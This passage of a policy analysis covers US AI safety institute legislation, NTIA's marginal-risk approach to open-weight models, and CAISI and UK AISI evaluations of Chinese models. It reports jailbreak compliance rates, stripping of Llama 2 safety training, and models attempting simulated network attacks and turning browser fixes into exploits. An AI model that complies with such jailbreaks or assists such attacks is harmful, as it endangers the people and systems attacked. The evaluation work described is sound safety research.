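Both bills would authorize spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money in an appropriations law, and it could provide less. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, but withdrew his amendment because he did not yet know how much the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

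NAIRR has made more progress. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers and educators computing power and datasets, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the NSF announced a new center in September 2026 to widen access to these resources. The House committee voted 29–0 in June for a bill to put NAIRR into law. Academic evaluators may therefore find it easier to get computing power, but NAIRR cannot give them access to a company's unreleased model.

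### What H.R. 8516 would change

Congress still has not established the center in law, so a later Commerce secretary could close or reorganize it. Representatives Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed to change this in H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

Section 101 of the bill would require NIST's director to establish the center, subject to available funds, and run it or appoint someone else to do so. The center could evaluate AI systems, study how to measure their safety and security, and help develop voluntary standards. A consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups would support it. The director would report to Congress each year on the center's budget and goals. These provisions would expire after six years.

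The bill would also apply NIST's scientific integrity rules to the center, with a confidential and anonymous way to report violations. This could help an employee who believed officials had altered a finding for political reasons. But section 101 would not require the center to publish its evaluations of particular models, so it could continue to keep them private.

The bill also would not require companies to share data with the center or give the center any new enforcement authority. It would forbid federal, state and local agencies to regulate a company using information the company had shared with the center. This protection might encourage companies to share more. But Goodman wanted evaluations to have consequences, and if the center found a serious flaw using a company's confidential data, a regulator could not use that data to act against the company.

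A different bill comes closer to recommendation 6. On 23 July Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer. It covers only developers of the most advanced models, so a small company's hiring tool would not be covered even if it could seriously harm people's rights. The bill would also set uniform national standards, which its sponsors want to replace differing state rules.

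Congress has until 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, to pass any of these bills. After that, their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

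## Gathering evidence on open-weight models

For its second report, NTIA needed test results to answer the narrower question of whether the government should stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks effectively. It therefore recommended leaving weights unrestricted while the government built that capacity.

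### What counts as marginal risk

NTIA based its finding on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

- It is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition.
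- It comes from future models and goes beyond the risk from weights that people can already download.

There were good reasons to expect some marginal risk. A company that keeps its model weights private can watch for misuse, block requests and cut off users, but it loses all these controls once it publishes the weights. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

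Evidence of actual harm was harder to find. In July 2024, NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, gave people more help toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. Its firmest finding was that open models had worsened the problem of sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, more than closed models and older tools had. But the image generators responsible had well under 10 billion parameters, too few to be in the class of models President Biden had asked NTIA to study.

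Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may not find evidence that a model is dangerous until after its release, when restricting it would achieve little. NTIA believed that banning releases would not solve this problem, because a ban would also cut off much of the research that produces the evidence. It added that a ban could slow work on safety and drive talent abroad.

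NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, saying that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk". That choice is defensible, but a mistake under it is harder to undo than an unnecessary restriction, because nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. NTIA's approach therefore works only if the government gets early warning of risks.

### Collecting, evaluating and acting

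NTIA proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would support research, encourage audits of advanced models and, where it had the authority, require them. It would also keep a list of specific risks. Each risk would have at least one indicator, a threshold for that indicator and a set of possible responses.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. This would take lawyers and social scientists as well as technical staff.
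3. **Act on it.** If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would consider intervening. It could restrict access to a model or act elsewhere, for example by limiting access to dangerous materials or improving filters for fraudulent email.

NTIA mentioned the US AI Safety Institute in only one paragraph, under the first step, and nowhere in its 286 notes, although it cited NIST's risk framework in the notes. In that paragraph, NTIA gave the institute's plan to test leading models before and after deployment as an example of a government audit of closed models. A few lines later, it added that independent researchers should have access to some closed models too.

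NTIA therefore relied on the institute for one important input. It gave "the government" or "the federal government", rather than the institute, the jobs of setting thresholds, measuring the lag and deciding when to act.

### Why closed models could give a warning

NTIA wanted tests of closed models because those models usually gain new capabilities first. Open models would probably follow within "months or years". If testers found a dangerous capability in a closed model, the government would have time to respond before an open model caught up. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway".

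The length of the runway matters because testing, deciding and acting all take time. Suppose that a closed model shows a worrying capability, that testing takes two months, and that officials need six more to agree on a restriction and bring it into force. The restriction would arrive four months before the first open model with that capability if the runway were 12 months, but two months after it if the runway were six. Testing models before their release helps because this process can begin sooner.

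NTIA quoted outside organizations on how long open models take to match closed ones, rather than making its own estimate. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, noted that Meta's Llama 2 had rivaled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

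For the forecast to work, testers have to measure what a closed model can do without its safeguards, because people can strip the safeguards from an open one. The forecast also fails if an open model gains a capability before any closed model does. This could happen with biological design tools, which help scientists study and design things such as proteins. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that most current tools were open models from academic laboratories. In that field there may be no closed model to test, and so no time to prepare. NTIA acknowledged that closed models were only one of the leading indicators the government would need.

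### A worked example

In an appendix, NTIA showed how a decision might work for the risk that AI could enable more people to make a weapon. The possible responses depend on how much training a person would need, even with a model's help, and how easily they could get the materials.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
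| Local store or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
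| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" stands for restricting open weights and access to closed models, but only for specific classes of model. "Materials" stands for restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" stands for security controls on customers who train a closed model further on sensitive data.

NTIA gave the example of a person with a specialized master's degree who could make a weapon with a model's help, using materials from a supplier under no legal restriction. In that case, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the person would need a doctorate instead, restricting models is no longer an option. Whether the government considers restricting open weights can therefore depend on a judgment about one level of education.

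That judgment depends on model testing. NTIA suggested that evaluators begin by red-teaming leading open and closed models, with subject experts judging how much the models helped. The institute could have contributed to this testing. The supply of materials is mostly a matter for other agencies, such as those that license sellers or track purchases, although NTIA also wanted evaluators to check whether a model made easily available materials more useful.

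NTIA left the choice between responses to "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" but didn't name one. It expected that agencies might have to work together because they have different legal powers. Not naming a responsible agency is a serious gap, because nobody would have the job of settling disagreements between them. For example, an agency that controls materials might prefer restrictions on models, or vice versa.

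The grid also leaves out marginal risk. An open model that gives no more help than a closed one would land in the same cell as a model that gives far more. The agency would have to make that comparison, and weigh the benefits of open models, outside the grid. NTIA meant the grid only as an illustration and did not recommend its thresholds or responses for real use.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

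In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Restricting American developers at that time would have kept the most capable weights out of circulation, at least for a while.

By mid-2026 this was no longer true. The renamed institute, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and described alarm in Washington.

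Tests of American closed models can still predict what Chinese open models will soon be able to do. But the US government cannot control whether a Chinese company publishes its weights. NTIA had warned that the risks would persist whatever the US did unless other capable countries also restricted weights. The government could order American websites not to host a model, but people could share copies in other ways. The French company Mistral had already released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

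In the worked example, restricting weights would therefore achieve much less against a Chinese model, while restricting materials would work as well as before. The forecast is now most useful to people who can prepare for a capability without preventing its spread, such as network defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached this conclusion in its own study of open models and cyberattacks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes the institute as saying that defenders "have a short window to prepare". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, took the study to mean that the gap was shrinking.

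### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models since 2025, but its instructions came from the White House's AI Action Plan, not from NTIA's report. Because the plan also covered foreign influence and international competition, CAISI measured more than dangerous capabilities.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives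 as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". His claim is about competition, while NTIA's question was about marginal risk. A model can perform worse than its American rivals and still give an attacker new help. The jailbreak figures are also of little use for judging marginal risk, since a determined user can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, including an American one. They are more useful to a business choosing a model for its own products.

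In December 2025, CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics, but the scores were more mixed. On one cybersecurity benchmark, both models scored 40%, far behind GPT-5's 73.5%. On another, Kimi scored much higher than DeepSeek, 50.5% to 36.7%. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

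CAISI first put a number on the lag in its next DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

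p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the test results and converted the abilities into points, so that every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

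CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included two that were not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But it estimated the cybersecurity score from only a subset of the tasks. More importantly, the eight-month figure is an average over five fields. DeepSeek was three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 34 points behind on a private software test. NTIA wanted to know how long it takes a particular capability to reach open models, and a dangerous capability could reach them much sooner than the average.

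*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is the evaluation closest to what NTIA had in mind. It appeared four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. It covered only cyber risk, and the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The testers also limited how much text a model could process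 in each attempt, which may have lowered the results of models that need to process more text to get as far.

### How long is the runway now?

Outside estimates of the lag are mostly shorter than CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the best open model with the best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looks for the earliest closed model with the same score as an open one. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones.

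| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as interpreted by CAISI | The same | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the earliest closed model to match it | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
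| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |

The first three rows are about the same model, and the longest estimate is almost four times the shortest. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference. The answers to public tests may have been in the models' training data, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI's private tests should be more reliable in this respect.

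Estimates of the trend also differ. On the tracker, the gap shrank from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The LessWrong post puts the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Epoch AI has also published an average gap of 3 months, slightly below its figure for 2026.

Even eight months is short by government standards. The BIS reporting rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind it, almost 15 months after Biden signed the order. A restriction on weights would be more controversial than a reporting rule, and NTIA expected it to need constitutional analysis because some courts have treated publishing software as protected speech. To act in time, the government would have to agree on its thresholds and responses before a dangerous capability appeared.

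NTIA left it to others to set the level at which the government should act. CAISI's published findings on the DeepSeek and Kimi models compared their scores with those of American models but did not name such a level. By July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from an open-weight developer, would have met a threshold of completing the simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, but it was still well short of completing the attack most of the time.

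In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. To judge this cyber risk under NTIA's test, officials would still need to ask how much the model added to what attackers could do with closed models or on their own. The June 2026 executive order provides for a threshold based on cyber capabilities, but that threshold determines which models developers may offer the government for early testing, not when the government should restrict weights.
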